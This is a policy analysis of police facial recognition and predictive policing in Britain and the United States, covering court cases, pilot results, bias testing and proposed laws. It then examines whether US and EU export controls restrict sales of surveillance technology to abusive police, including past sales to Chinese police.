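Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the first major case against live facial recognition in Britain. South Wales Police had used it about 50 times between 2017 and 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and had scanned an estimated 500,000 faces. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal unanimously held that the force had broken the law in three ways. It had no clear rules on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. Its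 data protection assessment wrongly assumed that scanning did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. It had failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the use of live facial recognition was disproportionate. They weighed the system's potentially great benefits against its effect on Bridges himself, which they considered minor because the software deleted his data almost at once. Critics of live facial recognition usually count the effect on everyone who walks past the cameras. The Metropolitan Police alone scanned more than three million faces in 2025, about six times as many as South Wales Police scanned in its whole pilot.

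### The 2026 challenge in London

Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when live facial recognition software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court.

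The High Court rejected the challenge in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). Two judges found that the policy the force adopted in September 2024 did not leave officers free to scan whomever they liked. The policy allows live facial recognition in crime or missing-person hotspots, in operations to protect events and important sites, and where police have intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be present. It also limits who can go on a watchlist and requires a proportionality assessment before each deployment.

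These limits still leave the police considerable discretion. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, explains that the force divides London into hexagons and scores each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon is a hotspot if it ranks in the top 25% of its local policing area. Because the ranking is relative, roughly a quarter of the map would qualify even if crime halved everywhere. Like place-based predictive policing, the method uses past crime records to help decide where police go next.

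Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the court did not consider whether it was necessary. The claimants also did not rely on the equality duty, which Bridges had used successfully. The judges excluded expert evidence about how well the technology works because it was irrelevant to whether the rules were clear enough. They declined to say whether the policy could cover permanent cameras.

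The victory is therefore narrower than the police suggested. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* quotes the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, calling it "a significant and important victory for public safety". The ruling settles that the force's rules are clear enough, unless it is overturned in the appeal Thompson has said he intends to bring. Britain's equality regulator had already looked at the wider question and, according to PublicTechnology's *Equalities regulator finds police use of facial recognition falls short* (2025), took the view that the policy did not guarantee necessary and proportionate use.

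### Did cameras in Croydon cut crime?

From October 2025 to March 2026, police in Croydon, south London, mounted live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture rather than on vans. More than 470,000 people walked past, and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by. That is roughly four times the rate in the Western Australian trial. The software produced one false alert.

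The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* lists some of the people arrested, including a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Another 37 arrests were for breaches of court conditions. A proportionality assessment would need a full breakdown by offence, since scanning thousands of people is easier to justify to find a rape suspect than to find someone who has missed an appointment.

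Police also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same six months a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Home Office repeated both figures when it announced plans for new laws. The figures do not by themselves show that the cameras reduced crime, because neither the police nor the Home Office gave figures for a similar area without the cameras.

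Suppose the area had 1,000 crimes in the first period and 895 in the second. If crime in comparable hotspots fell by 8% over the same time, Croydon would have had about 920 crimes without the cameras, and they could account for at most 25 of the 105 fewer crimes. If crime elsewhere rose, the cameras might deserve more credit than the raw figure suggests. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

Police chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places picked when their crime is unusually high often improve anyway. Each deployment also put extra officers on the street, who may have deterred offenders even without the software. Police had also used live facial recognition vans in Croydon during the earlier period, and they gave the vans' success as a reason for choosing it.

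The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras were on for only about 101 hours over 24 operations, or a little over 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime by removing prolific offenders or deterring others, but a study would need to separate those effects from the officers' work and check whether crime moved to nearby streets.

Police kept the Croydon cameras without waiting for such a study. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that they also planned to put cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

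### A biased search tool

Britain's worst failure involved retrospective facial recognition. Police run more than 25,000 searches a month against custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software used for these searches with 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, divided equally among the main ethnic groups.

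The results depended on the match threshold. At 0.8, the software wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate was highest for black women, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for black men. At 0.9, the software returned no false matches but missed about 8% of the people who were in the database.

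The volunteers included only 60 black women, so the exact rates are uncertain, although the differences were statistically significant. A false match puts someone other than the person in the picture on the list of candidates. The direct risk therefore falls on people with custody photographs, who may become suspects in crimes they had nothing to do with.

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads.

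That fall does not show how many useful leads police lost. Some of the missing matches were surely false. Others may have been correct but scored low because security camera images are poorer than the volunteers' photographs. To choose a threshold properly, police would have needed to know how many correct and false leads they were giving up, and for which groups.

The Information Commissioner's Office said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed to have learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, who oversee police forces, called the built-in bias "concerning" in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*.

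The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a replacement without significant bias. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But nobody knows how many people police questioned after false matches, and by June 2026 Big Brother Watch was citing a man police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The Home Office had expected the replacement to be operating during 2026, but in November it said forces could start introducing it in 2027.

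Live facial recognition has done better. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) states that independent testers have checked the algorithm in the vans the department funds. But research cited in the London Assembly's *New report* found that over half of the Metropolitan Police's 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average black populations. Since the force is supposed to go where crime is high, a fairer test would compare those areas with crime hotspots that police did not choose.

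### The law that followed the cameras

By December 2025 the British government had accepted that its rules were hard to understand, and the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) called them a "patchwork". People in Croydon who wanted to understand why police could scan faces on their high street typically had to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and detailed local policies. Live facial recognition normally needs only a police superintendent's approval, whereas the EU's AI Act requires permission from a court or an independent authority.

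The Home Office announced its proposals on 4 November 2026. A specific law would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and intelligence-led. A new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, though only in extreme cases. The government would also write a legally binding code of practice and require independent tests for bias.

These plans address several of the criticisms in *Bridges*. The test for using live facial recognition could still be weak, because the announcement says only that officers must believe wanted people "could be present in an area". That will almost always be true on a busy London street. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. It is unclear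 whether the law will set a minimum level of seriousness for the offence.

William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, supports the plans but wants more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He has also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways, which suggests that the current guidance leaves too much to each force.

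Police had already scanned millions of faces before any of this, and the government had spent £11 million on tripling the number of vans. Use has also spread beyond wanted criminals. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes a policy that lets officials use live recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which need not involve a crime. The Home Office points to its safeguards, while the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that mistakes in immigration records could lead officials to target the wrong people. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 London officers were also trying out handheld recognition in November.

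Campaigners wanted police to stop until Parliament had legislated. Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*, sets out eight groups' objections to the force's plans for live facial recognition. The groups reject the force's description of the technology as "just another tool" because it takes a biometric print from everyone who passes, an objection that a better law would not remove.

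In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, 59% thought it always or usually acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to fight crime, and 8% thought it never acceptable. Support was 88% for use against terrorism and 56% for use against antisocial behaviour. Public support helps explain why a democratic government would expand the technology, but it does not show that a deployment is necessary, and most of the errors affect a minority of the public.

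### American rules depend on the place

Congress has passed no general law on police use of facial recognition, but some states and cities restrict it. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019, and Maine generally limits searches to serious crimes and requires probable cause. In many other places, police follow only their own department's policy.

Local limits can be hard to enforce. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had spent two years receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, although a 2022 city ordinance allowed the technology only in searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police chief had paused the alerts in April, after the newspaper began asking questions.

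American police mostly use retrospective facial recognition, and departments usually tell officers to treat a match as a lead, not as grounds for arrest. Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that officers routinely ignore this instruction. He relies on a *Washington Post* investigation, which found that 15 of 23 departments with detailed records had arrested people without independent evidence. This shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it happens, because the newspaper counted departments and did not measure the share of arrests made this way.

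Robert Williams spent about 30 hours in custody in Detroit in 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph with a shoplifter. Three years later Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. In her case a victim had also picked her photograph out of a line-up. A line-up is a weaker check than it seems because the software finds people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to make the same mistake.

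Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. The settlement protects other people in the city, but it does not bind police elsewhere, and suspects can only challenge a match if they learn that police used one.

In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memo covers many uses of facial recognition by federal agents but doesn't apply to state or local police. Agencies had a year to comply, and their own AI officers can grant waivers. The memo also dropped the Biden administration's separate 2024 requirement to look for discrimination and reduce it.

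### Immigration agents with a face-scanning phone app

In 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs and returns possible identity and immigration details. Such operator-initiated recognition doesn't scan a whole crowd, but agents can point the app at anyone they stop.

The news site 404 Media published a Department of Homeland Security document that gave people no right to refuse a scan. The government could keep the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that agents could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. If so, ICE was relying on the software more heavily than most police departments' policies allow.

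The department defends the app as lawful and says it has a deliberately high match threshold and searches only limited immigration records. Agents have the power to question people about their immigration status, and a quick, accurate check could spare some people a trip to a detention centre. However, in an Oregon court case, an agent testified that two scans of the same woman had returned two different names. One failure is not enough to calculate an error rate, and the department has not published one that would settle whether the app is accurate.

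ICE also seems to have put the app into use before completing the assessment that federal rules call for. The department's list of AI systems, published in January 2026, described Mobile Fortify as high-impact and deployed, and its impact assessment as unfinished. The one-year deadline had not passed, so this was not clearly a breach. But it shows how little the rule restrained the agency during a period when, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago, agents used the app more than 100,000 times.

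### Predictive policing was easier to abandon

Several American cities have given up predictive policing. Chicago shut down its heat list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the cost. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing that same year.

The evidence on accuracy gave them little reason to continue. The research organisation RAND studied an early version of Chicago's list and found that people on it were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because officers used the list to look for suspects.

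Place-based forecasts have a mixed record. In an experiment in Los Angeles, PredPol's founders found that their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a police analyst did. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime of the right type. Both results can be true because each forecast covered a small area for part of a day. Crime is rare in any one such area and period, so an algorithm can do better than an analyst and still be wrong almost every time. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the forecasts.

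*Automated Racism*, a 2025 Amnesty International study based largely on freedom of information requests, found that at least 33 of the UK's 45 territorial police forces had used predictive tools. Thirty-two had used them to assess places and 11 to assess people. Amnesty argues that the tools repeat the bias in police records and should be banned. Police chiefs replied that data helps them direct limited resources.

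Amnesty's category of place-based tools includes crime hotspot mapping, so the 32 forces it counted did not necessarily all have systems like PredPol. The study did not measure how accurate the forecasts were, but it shows that police in Britain commonly use such tools. The Home Office's consultation on facial recognition did not ask about them. Unless ministers extend their plans, police could soon be subject to a specific law on facial recognition but still have none on forecasting crime.

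### Do courts and a free press remove the inconsistency?

Defenders of democratic police can argue that their use of AI surveillance differs in kind from an authoritarian government's, even when the software is identical. Bridges sued the police and won, and the High Court later approved rules in London that were clearer than those he had challenged. A government laboratory published the evidence of bias, and journalists revealed what police had done about it. American voters and councils banned technologies that their police wanted. A Uyghur in Xinjiang has no comparable way to challenge the police or find out how their system works.

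On this view, the rules that democracies promote allow surveillance under law, and democracies have courts and regulators to enforce the limits. China could use facial recognition on the same terms if it gave people the same protections, so democracies are not asking other countries to give up something they keep for themselves.

These protections are a good reason not to treat a camera in London and a camera in Xinjiang as equivalent. They are weaker evidence that democracies follow their own standards, because the rights test requires a government to justify surveillance before it starts, and most of these protections worked only after the event. Police in South Wales scanned half a million faces before a court found their rules inadequate. The press exposed the decision on the biased search tool more than a year after police chiefs made it, when the software was still in use.

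Britain supports the argument best on legal basis and openness. Its police publish figures on live recognition that critics can use to check their claims, and ministers are now proposing a law with real enforcement powers. Britain is weakest on the search tool, because police removed an effective protection without the data regulator knowing.

American practice varies much more. San Francisco's ban, Detroit's settlement and the end of Chicago's heat list are evidence that democratic institutions can restrain police. The Mobile Fortify app is evidence to the contrary. Its main safeguards are internal policies, which the agency or the White House can change without a vote in Congress, and people in the street cannot refuse the scan. Courts may yet limit the app, but the argument from legal safeguards depends on them doing so.

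| Standard | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The High Court upheld London's policy; a specific law is only proposed | No general federal statute; state and city rules vary widely |
| Necessity | Untested in the 2026 case; the proposed test may be easy to meet | Some states limit searches to serious crimes; many places have no such rule |
| Proportionality | Accepted for a small pilot in *Bridges*; not argued in 2026 | No general requirement to weigh benefits against intrusion before a search |
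| Independent oversight | Several regulators, but police did not tell the data regulator about bias; a stronger watchdog is proposed | No national regulator for police use; federal agencies can waive their own AI rules |
| Bias testing | Independent and published, but police kept using a tool that had failed | No general duty on local police; a separate federal duty to look for discrimination ended in 2025 |
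| Remedy | People can sue: Bridges won, while Thompson lost and plans to appeal | Lawsuits have brought settlements and local reforms, but suspects may not know that police used a match |

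## Do export controls hold democracies' own companies to the same standard?

Democracies hold companies that export surveillance technology to a much looser standard than they recommend to other governments. The United States blocks most sales to named abusers such as the Xinjiang police. But neither the United States nor the EU generally requires a licence to export facial recognition software, so a company can often sell foreign police a system for uses that the AI Act forbids in Europe.

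### Buyers, products and uses

A government can restrict exports by buyer, product or use. If it lists a buyer, companies need a licence to sell to that organisation. If it lists a product, they need a licence to send it to most countries, whoever is buying. If it controls a use, such as repression, they need a licence when they know a product will be used that way, even if neither the buyer nor the product is listed.

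Export controls based on the buyer, the product or its use can all fail. A listed police force can order through a subsidiary or a reseller. Product lists go out of date, and broad ones catch harmless goods. Controls on use depend on what exporters know about their customers, and some exporters may avoid asking how their products will be used.

Suppose a company wants to sell live facial recognition software to the national police of an autocracy. The police say they are looking for murderers, but newspapers have reported that they also arrest people who attend opposition rallies. Whether the company needs a licence depends on where it is based, who exactly is buying and, in Europe, whether the surveillance is secret.

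### The Xinjiang listings

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of restricted foreign buyers called the Entity List. In October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Exporters need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules. Officials refuse licences by default, except for a few goods such as protection against chemical agents.

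The United States cited human rights abuses in Xinjiang when it blacklisted 28 Chinese entities. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said the listing would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations" (Radio Free Asia, *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*). By July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed 103 organisations on human rights grounds.

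If the police in the example were on the list, BIS would almost certainly refuse an American company a licence. But the list covers 103 organisations and leaves out most of the world's abusive police forces.

### A facial recognition rule that stalled

American companies also need a licence to export certain police equipment, such as restraints and fingerprint systems. Officials review these "crime control" exports case by case and usually approve them unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk of human rights abuse (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Since October 2020 they have also considered human rights when companies apply to export products that need a licence for other reasons.

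The product list is out of date. Burke, Kang and Tau (2025), in *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat*, report that regulators warned sex shops against shipping novelty gold handcuffs to China while technology companies sold servers and software to Chinese police. The list has no general entry for facial recognition, so an American company could make the sale in the example without a licence, as long as the police were not on the Entity List and no other feature of the software, such as its encryption, required one.

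In July 2024 BIS proposed to close this gap. Companies would have needed a licence to export facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance or crowd scanning to most countries other than close American allies. The rule would not have covered software that unlocks a phone or a car. A separate part would have required a licence to send anything on the US control list to police, prisons or their contractors in countries under an American embargo or arms embargo. Those countries include China but not Saudi Arabia or Egypt.

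Under the proposal, the company in the example would have had to apply for a license, and officials would have refused by default if they found an unacceptable risk of abuse. But the proposal had stalled by October 2025, according to Burke and colleagues. The rules on exports to China that BIS issued in November 2026 dealt with other matters.

Exporters had objected since at least 2020, when BIS first asked for views on controlling facial recognition. Half of the 22 responses favored restricting buyers and uses over listing controlled products. Exporters said that surveillance products are common and mostly harmless, and that a list would soon be obsolete. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls under President Obama and began drafting a similar rule in 2016, told the Associated Press that 99% of uses of such products were benign. He said a ban on cameras that can read faces would "blow up international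 trade".

The 2024 proposal was much narrower than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected it to produce fewer than 200 licence applications, whereas the agency handled about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025, according to its annual report. The US Chamber of Commerce nevertheless warned that the change would "slow business considerably". The number of applications may understate the cost, because companies would have had to screen customers and might have abandoned some sales without applying. Even so, a rule on this scale seems unlikely to have seriously disrupted trade.

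### Did police use at home help to defeat it?

Surveillance in democracies has come up in the debate over export controls. Eric Hirschhorn, a lawyer who had represented a trade group for technology exporters, wrote that Beijing's surveillance was nothing compared with the half-million cameras in London. President Obama later appointed him to head the office that administers export controls. In the 2020 consultation, some respondents defended facial recognition as useful for airport security and police investigations where the law protects civil liberties.

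In these examples, people use democratic practice as a reason not to restrict exports, but the examples do not show that this argument determined any outcome. Hirschhorn was comparing ordinary cameras, and he also objected more broadly that export controls alone are an inefficient way to defend human rights.

Lobbying is a likelier cause. Burke and colleagues found that technology and telecoms companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists whose disclosures listed bills affecting trade with China. Bills to extend the controls to newer police technology failed in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013. But the lobbyists also worked on other issues, so the total overstates spending against these rules, and most bills in Congress fail anyway. The 2024 proposal also came six months before a change of president, and a similar effort in 2008 ran out of time in the same way.

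This is the closest evidence so far for the theory that commercial interests discourage strict rules, but it does not show that sales to police at home played any part.

### Europe's test of secrecy

French companies are subject to EU export rules, which do not list facial recognition as a controlled product. EU sanctions do restrict exports of some surveillance equipment to countries such as Belarus, Iran and Myanmar. For other destinations, the main control is a clause in the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses.

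The clause covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. National authorities can tell a company that it needs a licence. A company that knows about an intended misuse must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

The definition of cyber-surveillance items is narrow, covering only products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information or telecommunication systems. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) state that facial recognition software that analyses stored video "could fall" within this definition, but only if its main purpose is covert surveillance. Cameras that film people in public do not qualify, although a system that combines cameras with AI might.

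SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that many of the most worrying uses of facial recognition rely on visible cameras, so the surveillance may not count as covert. A police force could therefore buy a facial recognition system without a European licence, put up a sign announcing it, and use it to arrest protesters.

The guidelines leave one way around this problem, because surveillance in a public place can be covert if police use the data for undisclosed purposes. If the force in the example tells the public that it is looking for murderers but secretly identifies protesters, its surveillance might meet the test. But the software must also have been designed mainly for covert surveillance. The French company could reply that British police use similar products openly, in which case democratic police practice would help an exporter avoid the control.

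American officials had rejected this distinction three months earlier. In its 2024 proposal, BIS concluded that cameras are now so small and easy to hide that there is no longer any effective difference between systems that need a person's cooperation and systems that work secretly.

The company in the example might also escape the duty to notify. Under the guidelines, that duty applies only if the company has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse; knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. The company can't avoid finding out, since it has to investigate the buyer and look for warning signs, such as a record of repression. If newspapers have reported arrests at rallies, it should ask questions, but it could still conclude that this system was for murder cases.

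Exporters have rarely used the clause, and SIPRI thinks this is partly because they do not understand how to apply it. Businesses asked for worked examples, but the EU published the guidelines without any. Companies in the EU made 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products in 2024 (Mulassano, *Dual-use goods*). Governments blocked 487 exports of dual-use goods of all kinds that year, worth €200 million, compared with €77.6 billion in authorised trade. These totals do not show how many of the blocked exports were surveillance systems. The European Commission (2026) has begun an evaluation of the whole regulation, which could lead to a clearer rule.

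### Banned in Europe, legal to export

The AI Act does little to fill this gap, because it regulates what companies sell and what people use within the EU. Its ban on live facial recognition applies only to use by police, so a company can legally make and sell the software even in the EU.

Other bans, such as those on predicting crime from profiles alone and on scraping faces from the internet, also cover sales, but only in the EU. A French company cannot sell police in Lyon a program that scores people's risk of offending purely from their profiles, but the Act does not stop it from selling the same program to police in Cairo. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the bans to European companies that sell forbidden systems abroad, but the final Act left this out.

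The Act's approach is reasonable for live recognition. The same software can be used to find a kidnapped child or to identify protesters, so whether a sale is harmful depends on the buyer. This defence is much weaker for products that the EU has banned outright because it considers their risk to rights unacceptable. The EU already forbids exports of equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture, so it has a precedent for stopping exports of these banned products.

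| Buyer of live facial recognition software | American seller in late 2026 | American seller under the 2024 proposal | French seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang's regional police | Licence needed, refusal presumed | Licence needed, refusal presumed | Licence needed only if the covert-surveillance clause applies |
| Police in Cairo | Usually no licence | Licence needed | Licence needed only if the covert-surveillance clause applies |
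| Police in London | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | The clause is very unlikely to apply |

### American technology in Chinese policing

The best-documented sales predate most of these rules. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, concludes that American companies largely designed and built China's surveillance system, with German, Japanese and Korean companies playing smaller parts. The investigation drew on leaked emails, government documents, procurement records and more than 100 interviews.

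In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the "Golden Shield", a national police system for censoring the internet and tracking people the government considered troublesome. IBM also licensed a Chinese company, Landasoft, to sell i2, its police analysis software. Landasoft later developed its own product, which leaked emails describe as based on i2. Xinjiang police used a system powered by that product to decide whom to investigate and detain. In one week of 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them.

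Other companies advertised to Chinese police in terms that make it hard to claim they didn't know how their products would be used. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition". Seagate said in 2022 that it sold hard drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that helped police control "key persons", a term for people the authorities watch.

The companies reject much of the criticism. IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of i2 ever being sold to Xinjiang's police. It called its past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions". Amazon said Landasoft had used very few of its cloud services and had not used them for the Xinjiang crackdown. Dell, Cisco, Intel and others said they follow export control rules, and Seagate said it obeys all relevant laws.

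That defence may well be correct. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer at the University of Kansas, told the AP that the issues fell into a legal "gray area" and that he would need more facts to identify a violation. But if the sales were legal, the rules are largely at fault. American officials even encouraged the trade. In 2007 the Commerce Department hosted a webinar on selling to China's security market, and for more than a decade its export promotion service introduced American vendors to Chinese security agencies.

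The investigation offers stronger evidence of particular sales than of how much difference they made. Contracts can prove that police used an American database without showing that they could not have bought a German or Chinese one. Valentin Weber, of the German Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the police had little choice at first because China's own capability was "close to zero".

European companies have made similar sales. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to police and other institutions in China. The French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition equipment to Shanghai's police. Noldus, a Dutch company that makes software for reading facial expressions, replied that its product was a research tool and unsuitable for mass surveillance. Amnesty's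 study supports the claim that European rules permitted these exports, but Amnesty did not trace particular arrests to the products.

More recent European cases mostly concern other technology. Human Rights Watch found that EU countries, including Bulgaria and Poland, had exported phone interception systems and hacking software to destinations such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. Human Rights Watch also complained that official figures list types of technology separately from destinations, so outsiders cannot tell which country received what. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* quotes the European Commission's reply that it "attaches great importance" to the issue. Because the official figures lack this detail, it is also impossible to count how much facial recognition European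 companies have sold to abusive police.

### A voluntary code for exporters

Democracies have tried to turn their export policies into an international norm. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at the first Summit for Democracy in December 2021. In March 2023 more than 20 governments endorsed its code of conduct. They promised to share information with one another, to consult companies and civil society, and to consider human rights when they review exports of dual-use technology that buyers might use for serious abuses.

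The code is voluntary. It contains no common list of products or banned buyers, and a government can follow it without ever refusing a sale. It has the same weakness as the Guiding Principles that the Freedom Online Coalition published that month, which is that outsiders can almost never tell when a government has broken a promise to consider human rights.

It is also hard to credit the code with stricter rules. The Xinjiang listings and the EU's clause on cyber-surveillance came before it. The United States later proposed a facial recognition rule that would have put the code's principles into practice, but did not adopt it.

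### Human rights or rivalry with China?

American export controls only partly enforce a human rights norm. If they did so consistently, the government would apply them to friends as well as rivals and keep them when they became inconvenient.

Strategic competition does not easily explain some export controls. Exporters need a licence for handcuffs, for example, which have no bearing on the race to develop advanced technology. In 2021 the United States added the Israeli spyware company NSO Group to the Entity List, although Israel is a close ally. Spyware is not AI surveillance, but the case shows that the United States sometimes restricts surveillance companies from friendly countries.

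However, the United States has traded human rights controls for other goals. In 2020 it restricted exports to a forensic institute run by China's Ministry of Public Security over abuses in Xinjiang. It lifted the restrictions in November 2023 as part of a deal in which China agreed to help stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl. The deal may have saved American lives, but the United States did not require any improvement in Xinjiang before lifting the restrictions.

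Something similar happened with companies owned by listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had traditionally restricted only the organisations it named, but in September 2025 it extended its restrictions to businesses at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the change within two months because of trade negotiations with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the pause until 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions generally don't apply to Hikvision's subsidiaries unless BIS has listed them by name.

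The US government has been more persistent about advanced chips. For years Chinese companies could get around American chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Congress failed four times in about a year to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, to stop those companies from training advanced AI models. Enforcement has a similar emphasis. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concerns controls meant to counter China's transfer of civilian technology to its military.

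Commercial and diplomatic bargains can override both human rights and strategic concerns in export controls. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and national security experts objected.

The human rights motive was probably real in 2019, but acting on it was easier because the target was China. A foreign official who noticed that the embargo-based part of the 2024 proposal left out Egypt and Saudi Arabia could reasonably doubt that Washington applied one standard to everyone. None of the work on these sales measured whether such doubts have led any government to reject rules on AI surveillance.

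### Do buyers simply go elsewhere?

Nvidia, like other opponents of export controls, argues that banning American computing products "only benefits foreign competition". Most international deals in surveillance AI involve neither American nor Chinese sellers, so a buyer that one country refuses will often have alternatives.

The Xinjiang listings offer some support for this view. Kang reports that sales of American technology to Chinese police slowed considerably from 2019, after the sanctions and public outrage, and that Chinese companies replaced some of the American suppliers. Surveillance in China continued. Hikvision's annual reports show that its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 92 billion in 2024, although its profit fell slightly.

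Hikvision's growth does not by itself show that the Entity List failed. The list restricts what American companies can sell to Hikvision but does not forbid anyone to buy its cameras, and the company has a huge market at home. To judge the listing's effect, a researcher would need to compare Hikvision with similar Chinese companies that the United States did not list, and look at costs and product quality as well as revenue.

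In 2025, the listed companies Hikvision and Dahua were still advertising surveillance services for customers outside China that ran on Amazon's cloud. Burke and colleagues report that Hikvision also offered a platform that could run on Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision. If listed companies can rent American technology that they cannot buy, some of the apparent failure of export controls comes from gaps in the controls rather than from foreign competition.

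The effect of export controls also depends on when they are imposed. Engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government told the AP that foreign software was irreplaceable during the crackdown because it performed better and worked with the American systems police already had. Controls in 2009 or 2015 might therefore have caused serious difficulty. By 2019, Chinese companies had had years to learn from American products, so the same controls could achieve less.

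Refusing to sell makes a government more consistent even when the buyer can find another supplier. If France blocked the sale in the example and the police bought similar software from China, the protesters would be no safer, but France would no longer be licensing exports for a practice it condemns. Supporters of export controls often promise that they will both protect people from surveillance and keep governments from being complicit in it, but the evidence for the first claim is much weaker than the case for the second.

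## Do charges of hypocrisy change public opinion?

In survey experiments, Americans were less supportive of their government's criticism of another country when that country pointed to similar American conduct. Chinese people who read about discrimination in the United States thought worse of the United States but became more supportive of minority rights in China. Neither result is about AI surveillance, and both concern what people say in surveys, not what governments do.

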